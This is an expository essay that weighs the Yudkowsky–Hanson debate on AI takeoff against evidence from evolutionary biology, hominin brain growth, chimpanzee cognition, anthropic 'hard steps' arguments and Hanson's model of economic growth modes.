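Gray and Goddard (2012), in *Sex enhances adaptation by unlinking beneficial from detrimental mutations*, tested which explanation is right. They used baker's yeast, which can reproduce with or without sex, and evolved populations that differed only in their ability to have sex. The experiment ran for 300 generations of ordinary cell division with 11 rounds of sex. They also varied the mutation rate, and kept some populations in stressful conditions and others in mild ones. They concluded that the second explanation is right, and that sex helps populations adapt by separating beneficial mutations from harmful ones.

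In a longer yeast experiment, six populations had sex every 90 generations and twelve never did. After about 1,000 generations the sexual populations had adapted significantly faster. To follow the mutations themselves, biologists sequenced four populations of each kind at regular intervals. In the asexual ones, mutations that altered a protein were about as likely to take over the population as mutations that did not, so selection hardly favored one kind over the other. Some clearly harmful mutations took over because they were in the same genome as useful ones. In the sexual populations fewer mutations took over, nearly all of them altered a protein, and the biologists found no harmful ones. They concluded that both explanations are right.

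The two effects may matter at different times. *Sex initiates adaptive evolution by recombination between beneficial loci*, a 2017 study of animals that feed on algae, found that sex sped up the earliest stages of adaptation by bringing useful variants together. It suggested that clearing out harmful mutations may become more important later, as a population nears the best design within reach.

So sex makes selection more efficient, as Yudkowsky expected. But these experiments compare organisms that are alike in almost every other respect, over a few hundred or a thousand generations in a laboratory. They can't show how much faster life as a whole advanced after sex appeared, or whether the speed-up was enough to begin the new epoch he described in June 2008.

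### More searchers and smaller gains

Yudkowsky's guess that evolution speeds up with the logarithm of the population rests on the assumption that the benefits of useful mutations follow an exponential distribution, so that small benefits are common and large ones become rapidly rarer. The best of n such mutations is then, on average, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n times as good as the average one. This sum is about 7.5 for a thousand mutations and 14.4 for a million, so the best of a million mutations would be only about twice as good as the best of a thousand.

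This rule can't hold for every population. If useful mutations are so rare that each one spreads through the whole population before the next appears, a population twice as large produces twice as many, and evolution goes about twice as fast. In a large asexual population, useful mutations arise at the same time and compete, as they did in the yeast. Many of the extra ones are lost, so the gain from more individuals shrinks, which is closer to Yudkowsky's curve. Sex reduces this loss, and so changes how much a larger population speeds up evolution. This is perhaps the clearest way that sex changed evolution as an optimization process.

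He also assumed that evolution has to wait for new mutations, but it often doesn't. *Embracing Complexity*, a 2023 review of yeast experiments that began with genetically varied populations, concluded that new mutations are not the main source of adaptation. Selection acts first on variants that the population already carries, and it works quickly, particularly when the organisms reproduce sexually. A large population can hold more of these variants, so size probably still helps, but not only in the way he had in mind.

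A large population may even improve the material that selection works on later. *Synthetic Approaches as Empirical Tools for Testing Evolutionary Theory*, a 2026 review, describes work by Bloom and colleagues, who found that proteins evolving in large populations tend to become more stable. A stable protein can tolerate more changes without falling apart, so it is more likely to acquire a new function.

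In the laboratory, fitness gains usually shrink as adaptation goes on, rather than accumulating at the steady rate that Yudkowsky expected where each good design has equally good neighbors. *Parallel but distinct adaptive routes in the budding and fission yeasts*, a 2026 paper on 10,000 generations of evolution, notes this regular pattern. It need not hold for the whole history of life, because a flask with the same food every day is much simpler than the natural world, which keeps changing and offering new opportunities. But it does weaken one of Yudkowsky's arguments. He reasoned that the steps from our ancestors to humans did not seem to have become exponentially harder, and the experiments show that steps can become harder when the search itself hasn't changed.

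### Can evolution get better at evolving?

Yudkowsky's "protected meta level" requires that genes almost never reshape the process that selects them. Since 2008, biologists have shown that genes do so more easily than he suggested. They study this as evolvability, a lineage's capacity to produce useful variation. A lineage can get more variation by making more copying errors, and half of the populations in a long-running experiment with the bacterium *E. coli* evolved a higher mutation rate.

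Barnett, Meister and Rainey, in *Experimental evolution of evolvability* (2025), tested whether selection could do something more precise. They grew the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens*, which has one form that makes cellulose and builds a mat on the surface of the liquid, and another form that doesn't. They ran four groups of eight lineages, and each lineage had to switch repeatedly between the two forms by mutation. If a lineage failed to switch in time, the researchers declared it extinct and replaced it with a copy of one that had succeeded, so selection acted on lineages according to how well they could evolve.

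In two of the groups, the winning lineages had lost the use of a gene that helps repair DNA, which raised their mutation rates across the whole genome by 300 and 350 times. One group died out at the 48th switch. The last group made 80 switches over 720 days of growth. Its winning lineage had evolved a short stretch of a single gene that mutated extremely often, while the mutation rate of its genome as a whole didn't change.

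The stretch was a seven-letter DNA sequence that could repeat. A cell reads a gene three letters at a time, so one extra copy of the sequence garbles everything after it and switches the gene off. Losing the extra copy switches the gene back on. Adding two more copies also switches it back on, because the 21 extra letters make seven complete groups of three. Copying slips more easily where a sequence repeats, so a lineage with extra copies is more likely to gain or lose one. With one extra copy, such changes were several hundred times as frequent as in the ancestor, and with five they were over 10,000 times as frequent. As these mutations appeared, extinctions fell from 26% of lineages per switch to 10%.

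This is a serious counterexample to the idea that evolution can't improve its own way of working, though it also fits Yudkowsky's point that such an improvement survives only if it helps its carriers soon. In this experiment it helped quickly, because the same two challenges kept returning and lineages that were slow to meet them soon died out. Rainey commented in Scimex's *How evolution can improve the ability to evolve* (2025) that mechanisms that look like foresight can arise without breaking any of the principles of evolution.

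The result also depended on the researchers' rule for replacing extinct lineages, without which all four groups would have died out early. Selection among whole lineages may be less common in nature, where no one replaces the extinct ones. But it probably happens, since some disease-causing bacteria have similar mutation-prone repeats in genes that help them survive immune attacks.

More mutation does not always improve the search. A mutation rate 300 times higher reduces the information a lineage can keep, just as DNA's accuracy had increased it. The two groups with higher rates across the genome lost some of that gain in exchange for faster change. The lineage with the repeat avoided most of this loss by keeping the errors in one place.

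Smaller changes in DNA can also affect which mutations are likely. In *A mutational hotspot that determines highly repeatable evolution*, a 2021 study, biologists took a strain of *P. fluorescens* that had lost the ability to swim and let 24 separate lines re-evolve it. In 23 of them, the same single letter had changed. They found that silent changes, which alter the DNA but not the protein it encodes, could create or remove this preference. So the genome partly determines which nearby designs are likely to arise first. Kumawat, Lalejini and colleagues (2025) argued in *Evolution takes multiple paths to evolvability when facing environmental change* that it may do so in more than one way.

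These effects don't reliably add up to a better searcher. In *Historical contingency in the evolution of antibiotic resistance* (2019), biologists exposed descendants of the long-running *E. coli* populations to antibiotics. The mutations those populations had accumulated tended to limit how well they could evolve resistance. In other experiments, earlier mutations helped. In one of the twelve *E. coli* populations, for instance, they made it possible to evolve a new metabolic ability that none of the other eleven developed. Selection had favored, or at least tolerated, all these mutations for reasons unrelated to the later tests.

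The repeat in the experiment by Barnett and colleagues comes closer than anything above to a searcher that improves itself. A longer repeat causes more copying slips, some of which lengthen it further. Once the repeat had lengthened in a lineage, it was more likely to lengthen again at the next switch. The longest version that appeared had six copies. A lineage that can already switch in time gains little from switching faster, so selection probably did not favor much longer repeats. Lineages with the repeat were also more likely to acquire other useful mutations, which the researchers had not expected. For the improvement to continue, some of those mutations would also have had to make the bacteria better at mutating, but the experiment selected only for the ability to switch.

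## Human brains, language and the gap with chimpanzees

Animals had brains for hundreds of millions of years before humans appeared, and learning is a kind of search, in which a brain tries actions and repeats the ones that work. But Yudkowsky counts only human brains as a new optimization process, because only human designs are both general and cumulative.

Yudkowsky illustrated generality with a parable in *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, a post from 24 November 2008, about imaginary creatures that need arithmetic to survive. They first evolve the ability to add 5 to things, because that solves a common problem, and later the ability to add 6 to odd numbers. These special cases pile up until they cover almost everything the creatures meet, and by then a mutation for general addition brings no advantage. A person who understands addition, however, can add numbers that no ancestor ever met. Yudkowsky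 used "insight" for this kind of knowledge, which makes a whole range of problems easier to solve. He thought evolution had produced something similar in the ribosome, the part of a cell that makes proteins, because it can make far more kinds of protein than it did at first.

Improvements accumulate much more slowly through genes than through language. In his 2013 paper, Yudkowsky used two standard approximations from population genetics. If a new mutation raises its carrier's expected number of offspring by a fraction s, it has a chance of about 2s of spreading through the whole population. Spreading takes about 2 ln(N) ÷ s generations in a population of N. For an advantage of 3% among 500,000 people, the chance is 6% and the time is 875 generations, or about 22,000 years. If a second mutation helps only people who carry the first, selection can't favor it much until the first is common.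 A person with language can learn a better way to make a spear from a neighbor in a day and start improving it the next day.

### Believer and Skeptic

In *Surprised by Brains*, Yudkowsky imagined two agents who have watched the universe up to the first talking hominids (humans and their extinct relatives) but have never seen an intelligence. Believer expects many brains, building on each other's work, to design complex machines about a thousand times as fast as evolution. Skeptic takes this to mean perhaps 50% faster, and objects that brains have existed for hundreds of millions of years without doing anything of the kind and that a hand axe is unimpressive next to a dividing cell. Skeptic also can't see how brains would build anything without ribosomes. When Believer says that they will think of a way, Skeptic accuses Believer of treating brains as "magic fairy dust".

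Yudkowsky made even his character Believer too cautious. Believer's boldest forecast is that in a billion years, more highly evolved brains may design a machine with a thousand parts in as little as a decade.

Skeptic's best question is why chimpanzees wouldn't take off too. They separated from hominids only a few million years ago and share 95% of the hominid genome, so Skeptic expects them to be 95% as good at trading ideas. Skeptic also cites the economist David Ricardo's law of comparative advantage, by which trade can pay even if one partner is worse at everything. Believer answers that explaining an idea to a chimpanzee would cost more than the chimpanzee could give back, and offers several guesses about why a small difference in brains might have such large effects:

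- Learning may compound during childhood.
- Slightly better abstraction may let a mind move through the search space much faster.
- A brain may become powerful enough to control itself, which would create a feedback loop.
- Thinking may have a critical threshold, so that one missing part makes the difference between walking and flying.
- Hominids may have started down a steep slope of successive genetic changes that chimpanzees never reached.

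To illustrate the first guess, suppose that one young animal's knowledge grows by 20% a year and another's by 30%. After fifteen years the first knows about 15 times as much as it did at the start, and the second about 51 times as much. Believer adds that all the guesses may be true and may multiply each other's effects.

A reader asked how the dialogue was not a surface analogy. Yudkowsky answered that it was, and that if it proved anything, the debate would have ended there. He wanted to show how absurd human intelligence would have seemed beforehand, and the dialogue does this well. But he wrote both parts knowing which character was right, and an equally bold Believer could have made the same speeches about something that never happened.

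### Falling up the stairs

Yudkowsky developed the last guess the next day. In a cascade, each improvement makes the next possible. He suggested that hominids became better at modeling other individuals, which improved their models of themselves. This helped them nest one thought inside another, which made language possible. Language produced politics, which rewarded individuals who could outwit others, and mates then began to prefer wit. He thought the cascade never started in chimpanzees. He called the sequence an unoriginal guess and said the fossils can't easily show the order of events.

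He described it with the phrase "we fell up the stairs". Selection did not have to speed up, just as the island jumper in his June post did not. He thought farming had started another cascade, which led to writing and specialized work.

The cascade explains how a steady process can produce a sudden jump, but it also weakens the lesson that Yudkowsky drew from human evolution. If hominids happened to reach an unusually steep part of the search space, their fast progress reflects that steepness and is weak evidence about what lies beyond it. He acknowledged that he had only one example, that it came from a process very different from human thought, and that predicting what will cascade seems very difficult.

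### Did each step take longer?

Yudkowsky's main inference from human evolution, which he had made in June 2008, is that a mind doesn't become much harder to improve as it gets better, at least up to the human level. His reason was that roughly constant selection did not take exponentially longer for each step towards humans.

In the 2013 paper, he placed *Australopithecus*, a small-brained hominid that walked upright, about 3.2 million years before *Homo erectus*, and *Homo erectus* about 1.8 million years before *Homo sapiens*. If the second step had needed ten times as long as the first, it would have taken 32 million years. He acknowledged that he had picked three named fossils and could not show that the two steps were equally large. He answered that brain sizes, throat shapes, tools and campfires seem to have changed at a steady or slightly accelerating rate, but he described this argument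 as hand-waving.

He also had three arguments that do not depend on these dates. The first starts from the human brain's energy use, which is about 20% of the body's total. Suppose a mutation lets the brain do the same thinking with 19%. If more thinking brought little benefit, selection would favor a smaller brain and use the saved energy elsewhere, for example on the immune system. Economists have observed the opposite with lighting, where people may spend more in total when it becomes cheaper, because it is worth using much more of it. Hominid brains grew about fourfold while their design improved, so extra thinking must have been worth the energy. This is good evidence that the benefits did not fall sharply, but it doesn't show how much each extra gram of brain added to intelligence.

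The second uses the formulas for mutations. Suppose the steps had become so hard that the typical useful mutation gave an advantage of 0.03% instead of 3%. In a population of 500,000, its chance of spreading would fall from 6% to 0.06%, and the spread would take about 87,000 generations, or more than two million years, so evolution would nearly have stopped. Even much stronger selection on intelligence therefore couldn't have made up for a steep fall in the benefit of each mutation.

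But the formulas measure benefit in offspring, not in thinking ability. If people compete to outwit each other, a tiny improvement can bring a large reward, because the reward depends on being better than one's rivals. Yudkowsky allowed for this in the case of sexual selection, where everyone wants the partner who seems even slightly smarter, and he noted that an AI working on protein folding would get no such reward. The exception is larger than he suggests, because his own cascade relies on politics and on a preference for witty mates, so relative rewards may have driven much of the growth. Selection could then have stayed strong even as each gain in thinking ability became smaller.

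The third is that if progress became harder as it went on, other species should have been catching up with the leader. Millions of species are poisonous, for instance, and none has far better poison than all the rest. But humans had close competitors until recently. Neanderthals had brains as large as ours and died out only about 40,000 years ago. Shulman and Bostrom (2012) also pointed out in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* that humans have caused mass extinctions and firmly occupy the niche of dominant tool-user. The first species to occupy that niche may prevent others from following, however easy the route is.

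### What the skulls show

The earliest hominins (the human branch since its split from chimpanzees) had brains of about 350 ml, according to the review *Endocranial volumes and human evolution*. About seven million years later, late in the Old Stone Age, *Homo sapiens* averaged 1,499 ml, and human brains have shrunk since then. Another review, *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex*, puts *Australopithecus* at about 450 ml three million years ago, so brains grew by roughly 25 ml per million years before then and by more than 300 ml per million years afterwards.

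In *Quantitative uniqueness of human brain evolution revealed through phylogenetic comparative analysis* (2019), Miller, Barton and Nunn tested whether the increase in hominin brain size really accelerated. They compared several statistical models of how far each hominin's brain exceeded the size expected for its body. A model in which the increase sped up fitted the data clearly better than one with a steady trend.

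The most detailed evidence on how hominin brains grew comes from Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization*. They collected 285 fossil brain measurements. Many of the fossils have uncertain dates, body weights or species, so the researchers built 1,000 versions of the data with different plausible values and analyzed each with a different plausible family tree. They found that brains grew over time within species, and faster in later species, with no sign that brains grew mainly in short bursts when new species formed.

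This supports half of Yudkowsky's inference. Growth would have slowed if each increase had been exponentially harder to achieve, and over most of the period it did not. But the researchers also concluded that no single constant pressure drove the growth. Their results suggested that the strength of selection for larger brains varied between species and periods, and were consistent with theories in which brains and culture, language or social life reinforced each other. If selection became stronger, part of the acceleration came from more searching, and we can't infer how difficult each step was from the time it took. Yudkowsky had expected selection to strengthen and thought that, with constant returns, this could explain the whole curve. Without a measure of selection strength, moderately falling returns also fit the curve.

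The growth may have been less smooth than this. *Endocranial volumes and human evolution* describes long periods in which brain size hardly changed, both within regions and across the Old World, and concludes that processes within species can't explain the pattern. Püschel and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion using a method that separates changes within species from differences between them. Their method seems better suited to the question, but 285 measurements over seven million years leave a lot of room for disagreement.

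A bigger problem is that brain size is a poor measure of intelligence. *Homo floresiensis*, which lived on an Indonesian island until about 50,000 years ago, made sophisticated tools with a brain of about 430 ml, no larger than an ape's. Among living people, brain size and measured IQ correlate at only about 0.3, and childhood nutrition might affect both. Yudkowsky accepted that selection for larger brains has not been strong in recent times, and that either extra thinking or extra brain tissue may now bring much smaller benefits than before. So the latest part of the record may show the leveling off that he said was missing, although difficult births or a lack of reproductive reward could be the cause. The mathematician John von Neumann, his example of extreme intelligence, had only one child.

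### A larger ape brain, or something new?

Human and chimpanzee brains have much the same gross anatomy, though the human prefrontal cortex is larger. In *Equal numbers of neuronal and nonneuronal cells make the human brain an isometrically scaled-up primate brain* (2009), Azevedo, Herculano-Houzel and colleagues estimated that a human brain has about 86 billion neurons, roughly the number expected for a primate brain of its size.

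Yudkowsky thought most of the difference was in how the brain works rather than in its size. Organs can change size quickly under strong selection, so he thought evolution would have produced humans much sooner if enlarging an *Australopithecus* brain fourfold had been enough. This is plausible, but food and childbirth may have limited brain growth for long periods even if size mattered most. He attributed the similar anatomy of human and chimpanzee brains to the short time since their common ancestor, only a few hundred thousand generations. Selection can spread many independent improvements at once, but a complex new organ needs a long series of mutations that each depend on earlier ones.

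It matters for the argument about AI how much of the human advantage comes from the individual brain. Humans landed on the Moon, but no one could have done it alone. There are far more of us than chimpanzees, and we share what we know. The more of our success we credit to numbers and language, the less we can credit to improvements in the brain.

In the best-known direct comparison, *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (2007), Herrmann, Call and colleagues gave the same tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged two and a half, who were too young to have learned much at school. On physical tasks, such as tracking a hidden reward or judging quantities, the children and the chimpanzees both got about 68% right, and the orangutans 59%. On social tasks, such as copying a solution or following someone's gaze, the children got about 74% right, the chimpanzees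 36% and the orangutans 33%. The researchers concluded that children have a special ability to learn from others, which they then use to learn everything else, rather than simply more general intelligence.

The result doesn't show that adult humans and chimpanzees reason equally well about the physical world, because children of that age have most of their development ahead of them. The social gap may also have looked larger than it is, since the apes had to learn from and communicate with human experimenters while the children dealt with their own species.

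In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich argued that human success depends on knowledge that no individual could work out alone. One of his examples is the Burke and Wills expedition, whose members ran out of supplies in the Australian interior in 1861. They ate plenty of nardoo, a fern that local Aboriginal people used as food, but did not prepare it safely and grew weaker. Their brains were no worse than those of the people around them, but they lacked the instructions that earlier generations had built up.

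Experiments have since narrowed the gap between humans and other animals in this kind of learning. Van Leeuwen, DeTroy and colleagues (2024), in *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate*, gave 66 chimpanzees a puzzle box for three months, and none solved it. They then trained one chimpanzee in each of two groups, and 14 others learned the skill. Also in 2024, Bridges and colleagues found that bumblebees could learn a two-step task from trained bees, although untrained colonies never discovered it. So other animals can acquire skills they would probably not invent. In both experiments, however, humans supplied the first solution, and neither experiment showed animals improving the skill over generations.

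If humans succeeded mostly by crossing a threshold into sharing knowledge, that may have been a one-time gain, in which case a smarter AI would not gain as much over humans as humans gained over chimpanzees. Yudkowsky set out this argument carefully in 2013, then answered that we may be only a small part of the way across that threshold. People share knowledge slowly, through speech and writing, and have to spend years at school, while AIs might copy whole skills and minds.

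He also gave the counterargument that going from no sharing to 1% might multiply a society's abilities far more than going from 1% to 99%. A thousand individuals who share a little could beat a hundred million who share nothing, while a thousand who share perfectly might still lose to a hundred million who share a little. He replied that if the first bit of sharing had brought most of the gain, the printing press should not have had such large effects. He admitted that growth records alone can hardly settle the matter.

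If culture explains most of the gap between humans and chimpanzees, AI progress would depend more on a population of AIs that learn from each other than on one machine with a better design, which is closer to Hanson's view. Progress could still be sudden, since AIs could share knowledge in ways that people can't.

### Has the brain stayed the same since farming?

Yudkowsky's "protected meta level" requires that people have kept essentially the same brains while their knowledge grew. In 2013 he was shocked to learn of a 2007 paper by John Hawks and colleagues, who claimed that human genetic change may have become a hundred times faster since farming began. He thought much of this change involved traits such as the ability to digest milk and wheat or skin color suited to different latitudes, but allowed that evolution might explain some of humanity's recent gains. He also mentioned the economic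 historian Gregory Clark's argument that conscientious British merchants and shopkeepers had more children, and that this helped bring about the Industrial Revolution.

Researchers have since used ancient DNA to track gene variants as they became more or less common. In *Pervasive findings of directional selection realize the promise of ancient DNA to elucidate human adaptation* (2024), Akbari, Reich and colleagues compared the DNA of more than 8,000 people who lived in western Eurasia over the past 14,000 years with that of people living today. They identified 347 places in the genome that had very probably been under selection. Some of the variants that became more common are associated today with higher intelligence test scores and more years of schooling.

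So selection continued and may have affected the brain. But the researchers cautioned that they had measured these traits in modern industrial societies, and that the variants' effects on early farmers are unclear. Even if the variants made people better at learning, nobody chose them or used their effects to design the next change. The evidence weakens the claim that the brain stayed exactly the same, but not the claim that people could not deliberately improve it.

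### Why chimpanzees could not catch up

Hanson objected that chimpanzees had no way to copy human brains. Species boundaries block the spread of genes, so a useful change in early human brains could spread only as humans themselves spread. Innovations among humans also spread by imitation and communication, even between rival cultures, which has limited the first inventor's lead. Hanson asked what barrier would keep an AI's innovations from spreading in the same way.

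Yudkowsky largely accepted the biological point. In his 2013 paper he wrote that hominids would not have pulled so far ahead if their genetic improvements had been spreading to other primates. He compared this with China, whose economy was then growing at about 8% a year against Australia's 3% because it could import existing knowledge. He had argued in 2008 that humans would be in the chimpanzees' position, because a person can't install an AI's improved algorithm in their own cortex without technology so advanced that the AI could build a much better brain from scratch.

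That may well be true, but it doesn't answer Hanson's question about other AIs, which he repeated in the same discussion. Two programs can both be unlike humans without having anything like a species boundary between them. Yudkowsky later described conditions that might create such a boundary, such as AI designs differing so much that a project would find it easier to retrain its own system than to import another's improvements. This is a claim about software and secrecy, so we can't judge it from the evolution of hominids.

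### What evolution was selecting for

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, made a different objection in *Takeoff Speeds* (2018). He argued that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for their ability to invent technology, do science or accumulate culture, so it is unsurprising that a few fairly simple changes made humans enormously better at these things. Humans have a much smaller advantage at the tasks chimpanzees did evolve to do. AI developers, by contrast, try directly to make their systems useful, so Christiano expected them to make the easy improvements early, leaving no comparable jump for later.

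In a written discussion with Christiano in 2021, Yudkowsky replied that human abilities went far beyond what selection had rewarded. Our ancestors needed to chip flint, carry water and outwit each other, but the brains that evolved for this could also build nuclear power plants. In his view, our thinking separates us from chimpanzees because it is general enough to handle many fields our ancestors never encountered. He expected similar generality to have similarly large effects in AI, whatever its developers had trained it to do.

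Christiano and Yudkowsky disagree about the AI systems that come before a very powerful one. On Christiano's view, developers who want general ability should get more of it each year, while on Yudkowsky's they may optimize for it and still miss it until some change makes the other parts work together. Human evolution doesn't settle the disagreement, because it includes no case of selection for general intelligence from the start.

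Christiano's objection also changes how we should read the constant-selection inference. Shulman and Bostrom noted that much of natural selection acts on things such as the contest between parasites and immune systems, and that greater intelligence often uses too much energy or delays adulthood too long to be a net benefit. If only a small share of selection favored better thinking, minds may be easier to improve than the time evolution took suggests. But if that share grew quickly among hominids, their accelerating progress partly reflects a change in what selection favored.

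### Looking back from a planet where it worked

Any species that asks how hard it is for intelligence to evolve will find that intelligence evolved on its own planet. Shulman and Bostrom compared a universe in which most planets with life produce human-level intelligence with one in which only 1 in 10<sup>1000</sup> does. Intelligent species in either universe would look back on an unbroken line of successful ancestors. Our own ancestors' success might therefore reflect extreme luck.

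Philosophers disagree about how to correct for this. Suppose that a coin toss decides whether ten people or a thousand will exist, and you are one of them. Under the self-indication assumption, you should think the thousand a hundred times more likely than the ten, because your existence is evidence for possibilities with more observers. Under the self-sampling assumption alone, your existence is no evidence about the coin, since someone would exist either way. The first assumption makes it almost impossible to believe that intelligence is extremely rare, even given strong evidence that it is, which Shulman and Bostrom thought some people would find objectionable. Under the second, we need evidence that luck among our own ancestors could not have produced.

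Other intelligent animals provide some evidence about how hard it was for human intelligence to evolve. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature with a very simple nervous system that lived at least 560 million years ago. Octopuses have since evolved memory, visual communication and tool use, and crows and elephants also evolved impressive abilities separately from us. Because we would exist whether or not these animals had become intelligent, their abilities suggest that this part of the route to human intelligence was probably not very hard. But none of them reached the human level, so they don't show how hard the last part was.

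Yudkowsky imagined a crowd of people who each have five hours to pick five locks, where every lock takes more than five hours on average. The few who succeed will have opened the locks at roughly even intervals. Their times will not show which locks were hardest, because anyone who needed a hundred hours for one lock failed. If intelligence required several such improbable steps, we should find them spread across Earth's history of about four billion years. Two of them would rarely both fall within the last six million years, the time since our split from chimpanzees.

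Shulman and Bostrom concluded with high confidence that at most one hard step has happened since the human lineage split from that of chimpanzees. Yudkowsky went further and thought the time since *Australopithecus* was too short to contain any. The more cautious conclusion is easier to defend, because observers appear soon after the final step and so will always find it recent. That one step, if it happened, could be whatever started the hominid cascade.

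Shulman suggested another possibility in slides on the same subject. The common ancestor of octopuses, crows and humans may have had an unusually extensible kind of brain, and we would find such a brain in our ancestry because no other kind leads to observers. The later steps would then look easy on Earth but might be hard for an engineer who started from a different design.

Yudkowsky thought a step that is hard for evolution need not be hard for people. Complex cells and multicellular bodies each took evolution about a billion years, but engineers have had no comparable trouble making complex things out of complex parts. He acknowledged that self-replication may be an exception, because engineers had not yet built a machine that could fully copy itself.

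## Hanson's rival history as a sequence of growth rates

Hanson's history is about the total amount that people can produce. In his account, this total grows at a steady percentage rate for a very long time, then fairly quickly starts growing dozens or hundreds of times as fast. He calls each long steady period a growth mode.

Anything that grows by a steady percentage doubles at regular intervals, because each year's growth adds to the amount that grows the next year. The doubling time in years is roughly 70 divided by the percentage, so an economy that grows by 2% a year doubles in about 35 years, and one that grows by 4.7% doubles in about 15. After ten doublings, an economy is 1,024 times its original size. Hanson compares eras by their doubling times, partly because early growth rates were tiny. An economy that doubles every 224,000 years grows by about 0.0003% a year.

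### Hunting, farming and industry

Hanson worked out this account in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), which he revised until December 2000. Most of his data came from the economic historian Brad DeLong's estimates of world output back to one million BC (DeLong 1998). Hanson replaced DeLong's oldest figures with two newer population estimates, which gave him 54 data points over two million years. He measured output by the number of people it could support at bare subsistence. This is reasonable for most of history, when people turned almost every gain in food into more children rather than higher incomes.

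He then looked for a small set of steady growth rates that would reproduce the data. The table shows the results of his preferred model, from the revision of May 2000. Hanson included the first row, which doesn't measure output, because he thought a human economy had to wait for an animal with hands and a large enough brain.

| What grew | Doubling time | Speed-up over the row above | Doublings during the era |
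|---|---|---|---|
| Largest animal brains | 34 million years | – | about 16 |
| Hunting economy | 224,000 years | about 150 times | 8.9 |
| Farming economy | 909 years | about 250 times | 7.6 |
| Industrial economy | 6.3 years | about 145 times | more than 9.2 so far |

The 6.3 years is the doubling time that the economy would approach once the shift from farming to industry was complete. The world economy was doubling more slowly when Hanson wrote, about every 15 years, and in the model industry does not overtake the older mode until 2020.

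Hanson's formula allows a shift to be sudden or gradual. If the old mode produces x and the new mode produces y, total output is (x<sup>a</sup> + y<sup>a</sup>)<sup>1/a</sup>. When a is 1, this is x plus y. When a is large, the total follows whichever mode produces more, so the growth rate switches abruptly. When a is close to zero, the two growth rates blend for a long time. The best-fitting value of a was 2.4 for the shift to farming and 0.094 for the shift to industry. Hanson attributed the difference to farmers and hunters competing for the same land and labor, while farming and industry helped each other.

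He also tried a simple sum of four growth modes. This fitted almost as well, with an average error of 1.8% instead of 1.7%, and gave doubling times of 230,000, 860, 58 and 15 years. He found no natural interpretation for the 58-year mode, which seemed only to make the Industrial Revolution gradual enough. In June 2008 he gave engineers a simpler version in *Economics Of The Singularity*, an article for IEEE Spectrum, with doubling times of about 250,000, 900 and 15 years. Growth had therefore sped up about 250 times with farming and 60 times with industry.

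### From fifteen years to a month

Hanson's forecast assumes that the next shift will resemble the earlier ones and speed up growth by 60 to 250 times. Dividing the fifteen-year doubling time by 60 gives three months, and dividing it by 250 gives about three weeks. Yet Hanson forecast a doubling time of a week to a month in both the *Spectrum* article and *Outside View of Singularity*, a post on Overcoming Bias from the same month. He may have started from the 6.3 years in his earlier model, which gives 5.5 weeks when divided by 60 and 1.3 weeks when divided by 250.

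In the paper Hanson applied each speed-up in the table to the 6.3 years and got doubling times of 2.3, 2.1 and 1.3 weeks, which he called "a remarkably precise estimate". But the precision depends on the model. His four-mode model gave four possible doubling times, from about 18 days to four years, so the predictions of two models that fit the past almost equally well can differ by a factor of 160. He first announced the idea on a mailing list in June 1998 with a range of one month to four years, which reflects this uncertainty better than the 2008 forecast does. In the abstract of the December 2000 version, he claimed only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a doubling time of days.

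To estimate when the next shift would come, Hanson assumed that each era lasts a similar number of doublings. In 2008 he counted nine for hunting, seven for farming and ten so far for industry, so the shift seemed overdue. If industry lasted sixteen doublings, as brain growth had, he expected the shift around 2075. But six more doublings of 15 years each would take until almost 2100. The 2075 date is close to the 2072 in his paper, where growth was still accelerating towards a doubling every 6.3 years.

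The paper includes an imagined example of the next shift. In 2041 the growth rate is 6% higher than usual, so 4% growth, for instance, becomes 4.24%. The year before, the rate was less than 0.4% higher than usual. By 2047 the economy has grown by a larger factor than in the previous two million years. If a shift happened this way, economists looking only at total output would have almost no warning.

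Hanson tested his models by refitting them to only the data up to 1900. The four-mode model then predicted 35-fold growth from 1900 to 2000, very close to the 37-fold growth in his data. His preferred model predicted only 22-fold growth because it put the completion of the industrial shift much too late. Its estimate of the final doubling time barely changed, however, and he concluded that timing estimates were less reliable than growth estimates.

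In Hanson's formula, growth during a shift is a weighted average of the old and new rates, and the weights become equal in 2020. The world economy should therefore have been doubling about every 13 years in the two decades before then, but Roodman (2020) reports in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* that it took 19 years to double from 2000. Growth has not moved towards a doubling every 6.3 years, which weakens the case for using that number as the starting point for a forecast.

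### Why no single part runs away

Hanson's explanation for steady growth starts with machines. A tractor has thousands of parts, and a large improvement in one of them usually makes the tractor only slightly better. Further equal improvements to that part would help the tractor less each time. Hanson thought the same was true of companies, industries, and most of all the world economy, which has more interacting parts than anything else people have made.

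If an industry accounts for 10% of all costs and its products become free, the same resources can produce at most about 11% more in total. Hanson applied this reasoning to advanced nanotechnology, which he thought would mainly reduce the cost of capital for manufacturing, less than a tenth of the US economy. Computing is an extreme case. According to Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), a desk computer has roughly 100 million times the power of the best computers of the early 1970s, but the US economy has kept growing at about 2% a year.

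In the UberTool post that opened the main debate, Hanson described how people use one kind of tool to improve another, sometimes in a circle where each kind helps improve the next. If the circle is short and the help is strong, the tools can improve together very quickly for a while. Hanson called this a storm of mutual improvement. He thought such storms usually ended soon, and that no more than three in history had substantially changed how fast the world economy grows. Most tools need thousands of small improvements, which usually come from a large community of people who make and use them, so he thought a small group with a few brilliant ideas would struggle to get far ahead of everyone else.

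He also thought that each shift had given its pioneers a smaller advantage than the last, partly because people can copy each other's innovations. Trading partners also depend on each other, so they find it harder to displace each other than isolated groups do. He added that doubling times had become shorter relative to a generation, which left less time for an early lead to grow.

Hanson accepted an important exception to his argument about parts. Wages make up about two-thirds of income in rich countries, so something that could replace human labor would affect almost everything. He therefore thought only an innovation that replaced or greatly improved human labor was likely to cause another shift.

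### What a growth curve leaves out

Yudkowsky's complaint about Hanson's graphs also applies to a series of growth rates, because the rates don't show what caused the growth. Two towns might both double their output in 15 years, one because its population doubled and the other because each worker learned to make twice as much. Their graphs would be identical, but if people stopped moving to the first town, its growth would stop while the second town's continued. To know whether a trend will last, a forecaster has to know what causes it and whether that cause is about to change.

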